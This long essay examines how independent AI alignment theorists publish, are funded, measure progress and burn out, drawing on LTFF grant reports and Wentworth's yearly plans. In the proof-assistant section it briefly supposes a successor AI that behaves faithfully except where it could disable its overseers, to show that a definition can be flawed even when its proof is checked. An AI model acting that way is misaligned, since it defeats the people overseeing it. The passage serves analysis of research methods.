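Independents publish a lot of research agendas, explanations of their intuitions, and arguments about what the field should work on. The Alignment Journal declines without review any agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and any survey that lacks deep synthesis. Most of Wentworth's and Byrnes's early posts would probably have failed this test. *Natural Latents*, the paper with the translation theorem, looks much more like what the editors want. The journal can therefore certify the paper that comes at the end of a long project, but probably not the years of posts that lead up to it.

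The editors may apply these rules generously. One of the four papers under review is a survey of more than 20 proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI that emphasizes their limitations. Under the journal's published plan, papers appear on the site only after an editor has decided not to reject them immediately, so this one presumably passed that check. More speculative work has worse prospects. A theorist asked whether there would be room for philosophy that wasn't yet clear even to its author, and was told that seeming slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field.

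Every submission must also have been posted to a recognised preprint server under the author's real name. The largest is arXiv, which holds nearly 3 million manuscripts. Since 21 January 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026), all first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. arXiv changed the rule because fraudulent submissions were increasing. The change affected academics more than independents, who had no such address. In mathematics, under arXiv's *Math Endorsement* rules, authors may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a coauthor submitted. An independent with the same paper but a private address has to find an endorser.

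For someone like Demski, with well-connected coauthors, this takes one email. A newcomer who knows nobody has to persuade a stranger, as they do when they need grant references or comments on drafts. The journal also accepts other servers, including PhilPapers and SSRN, which may suit work on decision theory.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). An essay would therefore need peer review before it could be posted as a preprint, but the journal requires a preprint before it will review a paper. To avoid this, the journal's editors make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. The author has to explain the situation in a note to the editor.

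Two other features may be harder on unknown authors than on established ones. Reviewers will know who wrote each paper, because the founders think anonymity is hopeless now that people post preprints and language models can guess an author's identity. King and Worthington include bias based on who the author is in their list of known failings. The journal also lists papers publicly during review, so anyone can later infer that it rejected a paper or that the author withdrew it. This matters less to a professor with forty publications than to someone applying for a second grant.

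### What machines can check

Proof assistants such as Lean offer another way to find errors, whoever the author is. These programs check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions. AI models can now do much of the translation into that language, so a theorist no longer needs to find a referee willing to check pages of algebra.

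A proof assistant can't check whether the definitions describe the real problem. In a toy version of the tiling problem, a new version of an AI system is "faithful" if it makes the same choice as the previous version in at least 99% of the situations on some list. After ten rewrites, each faithful to the version before, the last version must agree with the original in at least 90% of those situations, because each rewrite introduces disagreement in at most 1% of them. A proof assistant would easily accept a proof of this theorem.

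But a version that behaves perfectly except in the 1% of situations where it could disable its overseers also counts as faithful. A more intelligent successor ought to choose differently in many cases, and the definition would count this against it. Checking the proof more carefully won't reveal either fault, because both lie in the definition. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept the theorem even though it describes no possible system.

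Demski's paper *Communication & Trust*, from the second ILIAD proceedings, has the same issue in a serious form. It concerns updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski proves that in a certain class of "fair" problems, an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified. Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the reviewer abstract reprinted by the Alignment Journal, doesn't dispute either proof and says readers may find them anticlimactic. His reservations concern what goes into them. The framework assumes that instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate, and it treats two agents who see different things in the same way as one agent who might have seen either. This suits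 updateless theories better than their rivals, so the theorems can't do much to settle which kind of theory is right. (Demski says openly that he built the framework for proving results about updateless decision theory.)

Sometimes a later paper shows how much an assumption mattered. An earlier theorem established that any sufficiently general and capable agent must contain enough knowledge of its environment that someone could reconstruct an approximate model of the environment by querying the agent. The proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe its whole environment, which few real agents can do. One of the four papers under review at the Alignment Journal proves a version without either assumption. A proof assistant would have verified the first theorem without showing that a more general one was needed.

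AI reviewers can comment on definitions as well as proofs, and they have improved quickly. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 a paper. According to the Alignment Journal's plans for using AI, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities. The AI reviews were especially good at finding technical errors and weakest at judging novelty and significance. In October 2026, King and Worthington found AI reviews better than human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviews were written by well-paid experts and editors and authors had considered those reviews unusually good.

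Any independent researcher can now buy a competent AI review that checks a paper for errors for a few dollars, or for about $30 to $50 from a specialised service. The review won't do much to certify the work, because an author could run it twenty times and show people only the most favourable result. A journal can prevent this by commissioning the review itself. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement.

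### The charge of insularity

Critics think that a field which mostly reviews its own work becomes insular, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports several versions of this complaint. One is that researchers, funders and friends live close together in a few cities and can easily mistake agreement among themselves for truth. Specialists in language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. One group of critics compared research on scheming by AI systems with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which researchers read more into the evidence than it supported. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so the publication isn't a hostile outsider.

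David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first answer comes close to an admission of insularity, and it can't be true of most independents, who have no colleagues and would gain the most from being read by strangers.

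The editors of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* have heard academics call alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to hubris. They have also heard alignment researchers call academic work slow, incremental, obsessed with credentials and unable to abandon failed approaches. The editors see substantial truth in many of these criticisms, but think people often aim them at the wrong targets.

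Researchers often avoid conferences on the grounds that they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. This is a serious objection for someone testing the latest models, but a poor excuse for a theorist who has spent five years looking for a definition and could post a preprint while waiting for review.

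Theorists can reply more convincingly by pointing to what conferences reward. The founders of the Alignment Journal argue that machine-learning conferences favour short-term improvements in capability over long-term conceptual understanding, and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. An agent foundations paper has no benchmark to improve, and the average reviewer at these conferences may never have seen the problem it addresses, so a rejection is weak evidence of its quality.

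This reply works only against machine-learning conferences. Philosophers and economists have studied rational choice for decades, and some of their journals would send a paper on decision theory to reviewers who know the subject. Another journal opened to submissions in August 2026. LMU's announcement, *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026), invited work on decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI, at no cost to authors. An independent researcher working on updateless decision theory therefore has several journals to try, though one working on natural abstractions might struggle to find a suitable academic journal.

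There is less evidence that theorists reinvent existing work than that interpretability researchers do. The critic of natural abstractions who repeated an earlier argument had missed a post on the same forum, which suggests poor searching more than insularity. An outside referee might not have known about that post either. But an outside referee is much more likely to notice when mathematics already exists under another name in economics or statistics, and a theorist who publishes only on the forum may never find out.

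Independent researchers have little financial reason to seek a referee. Turning a series of posts into a paper, with references and proofs that strangers can follow, can easily take a month. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted good forum posts as evidence of good work, so a theorist with a grant renewal coming up could reasonably have spent that month writing more posts instead.

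## Judging progress without agreed measures

A referee can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but theorists have no agreed way to tell whether it brings anyone closer to controlling an advanced AI system. The systems they worry about may not exist yet, so nobody can test them the way a structural engineer loads a beam until it breaks. A result that applies to today's models may also not apply to their successors.

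Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth argued that the field doesn't know which questions to ask or which details it can safely ignore. He compared inventing a measure of alignment and improving scores on it to making gliders fly further in the hope of reaching the Moon.

A correct theorem about the wrong quantity can be worthless. Wentworth gives an example in *The Plan* (2023). An engineer wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. For a simple case, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows X exactly, and one who picks up a 1 knows that X isn't 0. The engineer should have used mutual information,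 which is zero only when the leak reveals nothing about X. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in the signal. Engineers can take this measure from information theory, but theorists who study trust or goals are still looking for the right quantities to use.

Funders may doubt that the research they support can succeed. In 2019 the LTFF gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka recommended the grant because he admired the way Turner worked, although he and several researchers he had talked to thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about impact measures. If Turner had proved ten theorems about them that year, the two groups might have disagreed about whether he had made any progress.

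### What people count instead

Funders and readers still have to decide whom to support, so they use proxies for progress. These don't have to be exact. Wentworth points out that if a score is always within ε of the true value, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. A score does harm when it greatly overrates some kinds of work, because people whose support depends on the score then have a reason to do that work.

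Posts are the easiest output to count, but their number is a poor measure of progress. A theorist whose proposed definition failed can write one post about it or four, and other researchers learn the same amount. Refine produced many posts, and Shimi still judged that it had missed its main aim.

Votes and promotion measure what readers like, and readers like hopeful posts. LessWrong chose Wentworth's second yearly post, *The Plan* (2022), for its curated selection. The person who explained the choice said they weren't an alignment researcher. They were most impressed by the prospect that the field was moving towards a shared paradigm, and called the post one of the most hopeful things they had read recently. Two years later, Wentworth had largely given up on that prospect.

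Theorems are harder to produce than posts, but researchers can prove many of them about a poorly chosen problem. Wentworth made this complaint about MIRI's work on tiling, which used formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. He would have started with a model of anything that copies itself, such as a bacterium, then allowed imperfect copies and checked the model against evolution. MIRI's theorists could answer that an AI system rewriting itself is the case that matters, and that bacteria reproduce without having to verify anything about their offspring. More theorems on either side wouldn't settle this disagreement. The number of theorems is also a weaker measure of progress now that AI systems can write proofs easily.

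Citations are weak evidence of progress in such a small field. If five people work on a topic and each writes two papers a year, a paper they always cite gets ten citations a year without any outside readers. Citations made to criticize a paper also raise its count. The count can also be too low, as it was for Byrnes, whose readers wouldn't cite forum posts.

Uptake by other researchers is better evidence, because they spend their own time on the idea. Shallow Review's entry on *Natural Abstractions* lists work by several people besides Wentworth, including a paper by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. But uptake is easy to overestimate. In 2022 Wentworth wrote that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem, which he took as a sign of an emerging paradigm. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's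 work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic and that the two hadn't caught up for a while. Researchers can also take up a question because it is enjoyable or easy to start on.

A researcher's later job shows that an employer wanted them. Resolution hired Demski and Garrabrant while the tiling problem was still open, so their jobs are evidence of their ability but much weaker evidence of how close they are to a solution. If later jobs are the measure, someone who abandons a hopeless agenda and gets a good job running experiments also counts as a success, even though the grant paid for the agenda.

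### Sempere's study of early grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the most systematic public attempt to find out what the LTFF's grants achieved. He looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each grantee, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He then judged how the project had gone compared with expectations.

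| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| As expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Worse than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40%, which part of him found disappointing, though he adds that it may mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate in his table is higher by count, since the first two rows make up 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, and about 40% of the money. Both figures treat the six grants with very little information as unsuccessful. Without those six, the rate is 65% by count, and if all six had gone well it would be 74%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about people who left no trace online. Sempere first took their silence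 as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge.

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant better than expected, though he noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. By Matyuhin's account, the money kept the centre open until it could support itself, and it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated this grant as expected. Neither grant was for research. The ratings are relative to the fund's expectations, so a project could be rated as expected and still have achieved little if the fund had expected little.

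The study depends on one person's judgement, and outsiders can't check most of it. Sempere kept the other assessments private because a negative or mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. The researcher who suggested the study, Ozzie Gooen, had received $70,000 in the April round.

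The larger difficulty is that the study hardly covers theorists. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report lists 21 grants, including one for a biosecurity summit and one for a forecasting website. Judging by the descriptions, only four clearly went to individuals for theoretical alignment research, and these came to $120,000 of the $875,150 total. One went to Turner and the other three to independent researchers trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. The manager who recommended those three said each time that the research direction looked promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety from talking with the researcher. The fund planned to have researchers at MIRI assess the quality of the work of all three, but those assessments don't seem to be public.

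Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This supports the fund's habit of paying people who had already shown their ability through unpaid work. The difference may also reflect Sempere's method, since people with a track record are easier to find in a search.

### Evaluation by funders

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done such a study. Later efforts seem to have added little. The LTFF commissioned some retrospective evaluation and was unhappy with the results. Giving What We Can examined the fund in 2023 as a place to donate, but had limited access to information, partly because the LTFF hadn't set itself up for that kind of evaluation.

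Staffing partly explains this. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund for about two years, which she describes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, a year in which it received 878 applications. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. If six of them worked five hours a week each, they would have had less than two hours per application, even if they spent no time finding out what earlier grants had achieved. Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed public write-ups, because she thought making more good grants mattered more than informing the public about them.

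Bergal names seven public grantees whose grants stand out to her as "great", including Miles, the podcast AXRP and the training programme SERI MATS. Only Kosoy is known mainly for theoretical alignment research. The list shows what a well-informed funder was proud of, but a funder with a poor overall record could also name seven good grants out of several hundred. Parikh did not assess the fund's results when he announced its end in *Closing the LTFF*. Grantees had sent the fund progress reports over the years, so a better study than Sempere's should be possible if they agreed to it.

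### Why a record without hits says little

Hits-based giving makes evaluation harder still, because a good funder expects most grants to yield little. Suppose two funders each make 23 grants, the better one to projects with a 5% chance of a major success and the worse one to projects with a 2% chance. The better funder has a 31% chance (0.95²³) of no major successes, and the worse one has a 63% chance (0.98²³). Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to be looking at either funder, and then saw 23 grants without a major success, should be only about 67% sure that it was the worse one. Seeing exactly one major success is even less informative, since the better funder has a 37% chance of that result and the worse one has a 29% chance.

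More grants would help. Over about 820 grants, the number the LTFF made in its lifetime, the better funder would expect 41 successes, typically varying by chance by about six, and the worse one 16, varying by about four. An evaluator could easily tell the two funders apart if they could recognise a success.

Evaluators in theoretical alignment often can't reliably tell which grants succeeded. Suppose an evaluator notices only half of the real successes and mistakes 3% of the other grants for successes. The evaluator would then count about 44 successes for the better funder and 32 for the worse one, with random variation of about six for each. The real gap of 25 successes would shrink to 12, and more than half of the successes counted for each funder would be mistakes. Better definitions of success would improve the evaluation more than another few hundred grants.

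Outcomes are least informative when judging one person. A project with a 5% chance of success fails 95% of the time, and one with a 2% chance fails 98% of the time, so a failure is almost no evidence of whether a theorist chose the better one. A manager deciding on a renewal therefore has to go back to posts, references and votes.

### Wentworth's yearly plans

Some theorists assess their own progress in public. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes reviews his year and sets out a plan for the next. Wentworth's series is especially useful because he made predictions in it and later reported on many of them.

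Wentworth's plan in 2021 was to resolve the basic confusions about agency, starting with abstraction, and then build an AI that learns human values. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before advanced AI arrived, which he expected in roughly 10 to 15 years. He predicted the field would have a workable framework in about five years, though he was less sure that others would adopt it. He also expected to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

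He didn't get the algorithms. He and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and basically failed, though a test on a small image-generating network "worked quite well". Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, and he acknowledged that this pattern can mean a theory is becoming disconnected from reality. He still ended 2022 slightly more optimistic. He had privately estimated eight years in total, about three for the core concepts and five for getting them to work in practice, and he thought he was on schedule. Instead of aiming directly for human values, he now wanted to find out which goals an AI system could naturally represent, including corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.

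In 2023 he reported natural latents, which fixed a serious weakness in his earlier mathematics by handling approximation. He also explained how he and his collaborator David Lorell checked their ideas. They imagined several simulations of a solid object, such as a set of connected particles and a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. A good theory of abstraction should pick out the same object in each simulation. If an idea passed this check, they wrote a small program to test it, which took days. They hoped eventually to sell a product, so that customers would tell them whether the theory worked.

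The product was an image editor. According to *The Plan* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on the quickest and crudest version they could build, hoping that natural latents inside an image generator would match the things people want to change in a picture. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure because they couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong or the test was too crude. They came to regard the project as a "pretty major mistake".

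A reader reminded Wentworth of the image test he had reported in 2022. He replied that the new results were about as good, but that his standard was now higher. He now wanted to move one person's head in an image, whereas earlier he had accepted any natural-looking movement. He had good reason to become more demanding, but as a result, roughly the same performance counted as a success in one yearly review and a failure in another.

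By then he had largely stopped hoping for a field-wide paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He thought working with Lorell had roughly tripled his productivity and that they needed another three- to fourfold increase to be on track. Nobody else could check these figures, because productivity here means progress towards a theory nobody has yet. His forecasts about AI were easier to check. He guessed that the excitement about the reasoning models of late 2024 was overblown. If so, he expected another AI winter, a period of disappointment and falling investment, within a year or so, but none came.

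The latest post, *The Plan* (2025), came out on December 31. It describes natural latents as a major foothold, perhaps the only rigorous one so far, and says the main task now is to find the next one. Wentworth didn't know what it would look like and gave no odds of success. By his 2022 estimate, the core concepts should have been nearly ready by the end of 2024, although he had expected theory and practice to overlap. The five years he gave the field in 2021 run out around the end of 2026.

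Wentworth's readers disagreed about how much progress he had made. One, who had stopped following the details in 2024, thought natural latents weren't much progress. He argued that Wentworth was generalising from too few examples and lumping together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. Another thought that Wentworth and Lorell understood some toy cases slightly better and mistook this for being close to a final theory. This reader guessed that thousands of people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts. The first reader strongly disagreed, and ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment. Both had thought hard about the subject and rated Wentworth highly as a thinker.

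Wentworth is impressively candid, and most of the evidence against his forecasts comes from his own posts. But he also decides what each missed forecast means, and for five years he has concluded that abstraction is still the right problem. He may be correct, but a researcher who was wrong about this could write much the same series of posts.

### Would a boss help?

These difficulties may come from the subject rather than from working independently, since employed theorists have no better ways to measure progress. Wentworth's complaint about badly chosen questions was about MIRI, which had managers and salaries, though he still considered it the best organisation for such work. MIRI supported agent foundations for about a decade, and its leaders did not base their decision to let the team go on any measured failure.

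The opposing view is that independents suffer more because nobody above them can stop a failing line of research. An employer can move a theorist to another problem on the same salary. A funder can usually only refuse the next grant, which gives the theorist a reason to describe a failing project as going well. Still, independents can abandon failing work on their own. Wentworth and Lorell gave up on their image editor within four months, while MIRI pursued its engineering-heavy programme for about three years.

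How much a manager would help depends on how well the manager can judge research. Suppose 100 theorists each pursue one line of research, and ten of those lines will eventually succeed. After a year, a manager who judges each line correctly 70% of the time stops 63 of the 90 hopeless lines and three of the ten good ones. If the 66 theorists affected start new lines with the same one-in-ten chance of success, six or seven will be good, and the total rises from 10 to between 13 and 14. A manager who is right only half the time stops 45 hopeless lines and five good ones. The 50 new lines then include about five good ones, so the total stays at 10, and the year of work on the five good lines that were stopped is lost.

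The two views therefore conflict, because independents lose something by having no boss only if a person close to the work can judge progress better than chance. That seems likely. A colleague who talks to a theorist every week can notice that a definition keeps needing exceptions, or that no test could count against it. A fund manager with two hours for an application will usually miss this. The 70% manager also helps only by giving people new problems. If the 66 instead lost their income and left the field, as can easily happen after a refused renewal, the number of good lines would fall from ten to seven.

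A collaborator can do much of what a manager would, and Wentworth has had one in Lorell. Even so, the clearest rule for changing course in his posts is that he would shift strategy a lot only once AI seemed about 18 to 24 months away. A manager would probably also have asked him what result would make him give up on natural abstractions.

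## Why people stop: money, strain and better offers

Many lines of research end because a funder turns down a renewal, the researcher burns out, or an employer offers a better job, not because anyone has decided that the research failed. The field loses something different in each case, though people call all three turnover.

A theorist who runs out of money often still wants to do the research. They may carry on in the evenings, and a later grant can bring them back. A worn-out theorist may not want to come back, and is unlikely to spend the last month of a grant writing up half-finished ideas for other people. A theorist who takes a job often stays in the field, but has to drop their own agenda unless the employer wants it too. Demski and Garrabrant avoided this because Resolution hired them to continue the kind of work they were already doing.

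When a researcher quits, how much work is lost depends on who else understands it. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund paid one researcher $3,273 to help extend the ideas of Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. The researcher soon stopped, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fund paid someone else $28,320 to take over the project. Cohen still had the ideas, so the departure probably did little more than delay the project.

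Vanessa Kosoy would have been harder to replace. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report describes a $100,000 grant for her mathematical theory of alignment. Habryka, who recommended it, wrote that he hadn't managed to understand the agenda fully and had relied on references from other researchers. Almost all of them agreed that her approach was worth pursuing, but continuing the work would have taken far more knowledge than reaching that judgment. If she had stopped a year later, her posts would have survived, but her half-proved lemmas and her reasons for rejecting other definitions might have been lost.

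One way to insure against this is to pay a second person to learn the agenda. In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth, and Duleba now has a similar role.

### One researcher's four years

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is a detailed account by a software developer in southern Japan who tried for four years to become an alignment researcher and then gave up. Most of his work was programming and machine-learning experiments, so he isn't a typical theorist, but like independent theorists he depended on small grants.

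He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems during training. He spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. Then he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software he hoped would get him hired. Ought, a nonprofit working on alignment, didn't hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

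Around the end of 2018 he left his part-time job because Paul Christiano had agreed to fund him. The money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. He had settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover his social insurance and savings for periods without income. In the first few months he wrote a program based on one of the field's proposals. From June he read the main posts on the Alignment Forum, wrote up 23 possible projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran experiments.

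His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He applied to the LTFF and to a similar fund, the EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and had chosen his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp, which ran from March to May. The LTFF had given that same camp $29,000, according to Habryka's report on the grants of November 2019. On 12 March 2020 he announced that he was leaving.

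He described a circular problem. Researchers need funding for the time and travel that help them get results and build relationships, but funders want to see results and relationships first. He lived far from other alignment researchers and didn't want to move, for family reasons. A single job application could take him a week. He also blamed himself for wasting time, which he got under control only at the start of 2020, and for jumping between areas, which meant each project started from scratch. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying.

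Money was only part of the reason he stopped. He could have returned to part-time work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again, but he wrote that he didn't feel like it after four years of doing what he thought he should do. He also missed being able to tell whether his work was any good, as he could with software. With research, he always doubted whether it was useful. More feedback might have helped, but he thought getting it would take time and relationships. He had lost his funding, was tired of the work and had a more enjoyable career available, and a survey that allowed only one reason for leaving would have missed most of this.

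Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing aspiring researchers, guessed in the comments under *I'm leaving AI alignment* that most people in his position would quit after a few years without better support. When she asked what would have helped, he said he had needed a mentor in early 2016 who could make time for a weekly call, notice that he lacked the basics and tell him to study for a year or two.

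Another commenter thought he had limited himself by applying only to alignment organisations. The commenter suspected that most people could first work elsewhere as a machine-learning engineer for a year or two with little effect on their eventual impact, but added that this might not suit people who only wanted to do theory. That is a large exception, since few ordinary employers will pay someone to learn agent foundations. A theorist could take a doctorate in logic or mathematics, but it would last years and might lead into another field.

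A third commenter had more or less given up on contributing to alignment by 2005 and later became a software engineer. In 2017 they realized they could contribute and took up alignment as a hobby. rmoehn also stayed involved. He found a software job he considered valuable, and the following winter he coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

### What the grants allowed people to live on

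rmoehn's $5,000 a month was more than the LTFF expected some theorists to live on at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report describes a $30,000 grant for work on self-reference, which the manager expected to support about a year and a half of research. By the end of 2021, the fund was recommending far higher rates.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
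| August 2019: work on self-reference | $30,000 | about 18 months | $1,700 |
| November 2019: a mathematician's move into AI safety | $43,000 | 12 months | $3,600 |
| Spring 2021: Shimi's independent research | $60,000 | 12 months | $5,000 |
| Late 2021: apprenticeship with Wentworth | $45,000 | 9 months | $5,000 |
| Late 2021: Wentworth's general research | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,300 |
| Late 2021: anonymous researcher with a strong record | $90,000 | 6 months | $15,000 |

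These are only the grants with a stated period, and the recipients had different records and living costs. Some may also have had other income. Still, someone who left in early 2020 because money was too tight might have stayed on the terms of late 2021. Even $5,000 a month was not always enough. Shimi ran short of money at that rate, and the fund gave him another $17,355.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka recommended a grant to a researcher who had just left an organisation. He wrote that low salaries left people with little saved when their jobs didn't work out, so they quickly went into an emergency mode in which everything had to serve short-term income and they had no time to learn or build skills. He also argued that it was cheaper to help a proven person find a new place than to find and test someone new. Both arguments apply just as well to independent researchers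 between grants.

Funders may also expect more with each renewal. In mid-2021 Adam Gleave, one of the LTFF's managers, recommended a third grant for a theorist studying debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Gleave thought the work had produced several valuable insights, including a new problem with the method, but after several years of funding he would usually have wanted a clearer record of finished projects. He gave the theorist the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk. Bergal and colleagues report that he also warned he would give concrete output more weight next time. The earlier renewal calculation used the same odds each time, but if the standard rises, a theorist can lose funding without doing any worse than before.

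### Twelve theorists and their grants

The LTFF's nine payout reports from April 2019 to December 2021 allow a rough count of who returned for more funding. Judging by the published descriptions, the fund made or recommended 19 grants, worth $667,355, to 12 named individuals for theoretical alignment research. These figures include doctoral students and Wentworth's apprentice but exclude forecasting, policy, experimental work and anonymous grants.

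| | People | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one grant | 4 | 11 | $352,355 |
| One grant | 8 | 8 | $315,000 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | $667,355 |

Nine of the 12 got their first grant in 2019, and three of those nine had another by the end of 2021. A looser definition of theory adds seven people with small, mixed or doctoral projects, such as a $10,000 study of impact measures listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report. Five of these 19 people had more than one grant.

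The other six from 2019 may have found another funder, taken a job, finished a degree or never applied again, so we can't conclude that they gave up. Kosoy appears in these reports only once, but she still works on alignment theory, now at CORAL. Wentworth's apprentice first appears in the last report, so these reports couldn't show a later renewal. We also can't calculate the renewal rate from this count, because the fund didn't publish how many of the 12 reapplied.

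At least three of the 12 kept working on alignment after these grants. Wentworth remained independent, Kosoy joined a very small nonprofit, and Shimi moved to Conjecture. The payout reports don't show what the other nine did next, and some of them may well have jobs in the field. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the whole group, and Sempere's study covered grants only through the April 2019 round.

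Some of the persistent theorists got little money at first, according to the reports. Wentworth received $30,000 in November 2019 and his next LTFF grant about 17 months later. The theorist who worked on debate received $35,000 in the 20 months before the third grant. Each averaged less than $1,800 a month from the fund, about a third of rmoehn's budget. They presumably also had savings, other grants or paid work. If so, whether people lasted or left depended partly on how long they could manage without the fund, which has little to do with the quality of their research.

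### Burnout

Burnout usually means exhaustion, growing detachment from one's work and a sense of achieving little, after prolonged stress at work. It differs from disliking the work or finding it too hard, though a tired person may struggle to tell which is the problem.

No published survey seems to measure burnout among alignment theorists, or to compare independents with employees. Universities have much more data on their doctoral students, who also do uncertain work for low pay. But students have a supervisor, a fixed term and a degree at the end, so their burnout rates would be at best a rough guide to those of independent researchers.

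The evidence from funders is anecdotal. In November 2019 Habryka reported that the LTFF knew of a significant number of people in the effective altruism and longtermist communities who struggled with depression, anxiety and other mental health problems. The fund gave $40,000 to a therapist who already worked with people in these communities, partly because some of them wouldn't see a therapist they thought would misunderstand their beliefs. His clients sent the fund many enthusiastic testimonials directly. These are good evidence that people wanted the service, but not of how common the problems were. Habryka also said that many of those who struggled were full-time employees, so a salary doesn't prevent these problems.

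Doctoral students can also be short of money. In late 2020, the LTFF granted up to $40,000 to an anonymous doctoral student because the student's university paid so little that it interfered with the research and raised the risk of burnout.

Independ researchers may fare worse than employed researchers because their income can stop twice a year, they can go months without learning whether anyone has read their work, and nobody tells them to take time off. However, they can choose their problems and hours, and they avoid conflict with a manager. We can't tell which matters more without data.

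Support for people under strain has been hard to fund. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended $20,000 for a project to prevent burnout and raise productivity in these communities. CEA turned it down because it didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA declined again, this time because it considered the project outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor eventually paid for it.

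### Does ranking people make it worse?

The November 2022 post *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* blames burnout on a habit of treating each person's ability as fixed and easy to measure. On this view, people who estimate that their research ability falls below some threshold should do something else. The writer had taken alignment seriously for about a year and was leaving Stanford to work on it.

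The author argues that people can improve a great deal, that a year of research is too short to judge how good someone will become, and that it is discouraging to live among people who keep hinting that you aren't good enough and never could be. They think this discouragement is probably a large cause of burnout, but don't claim that it is the only one or that burnout is more common in the community than elsewhere.

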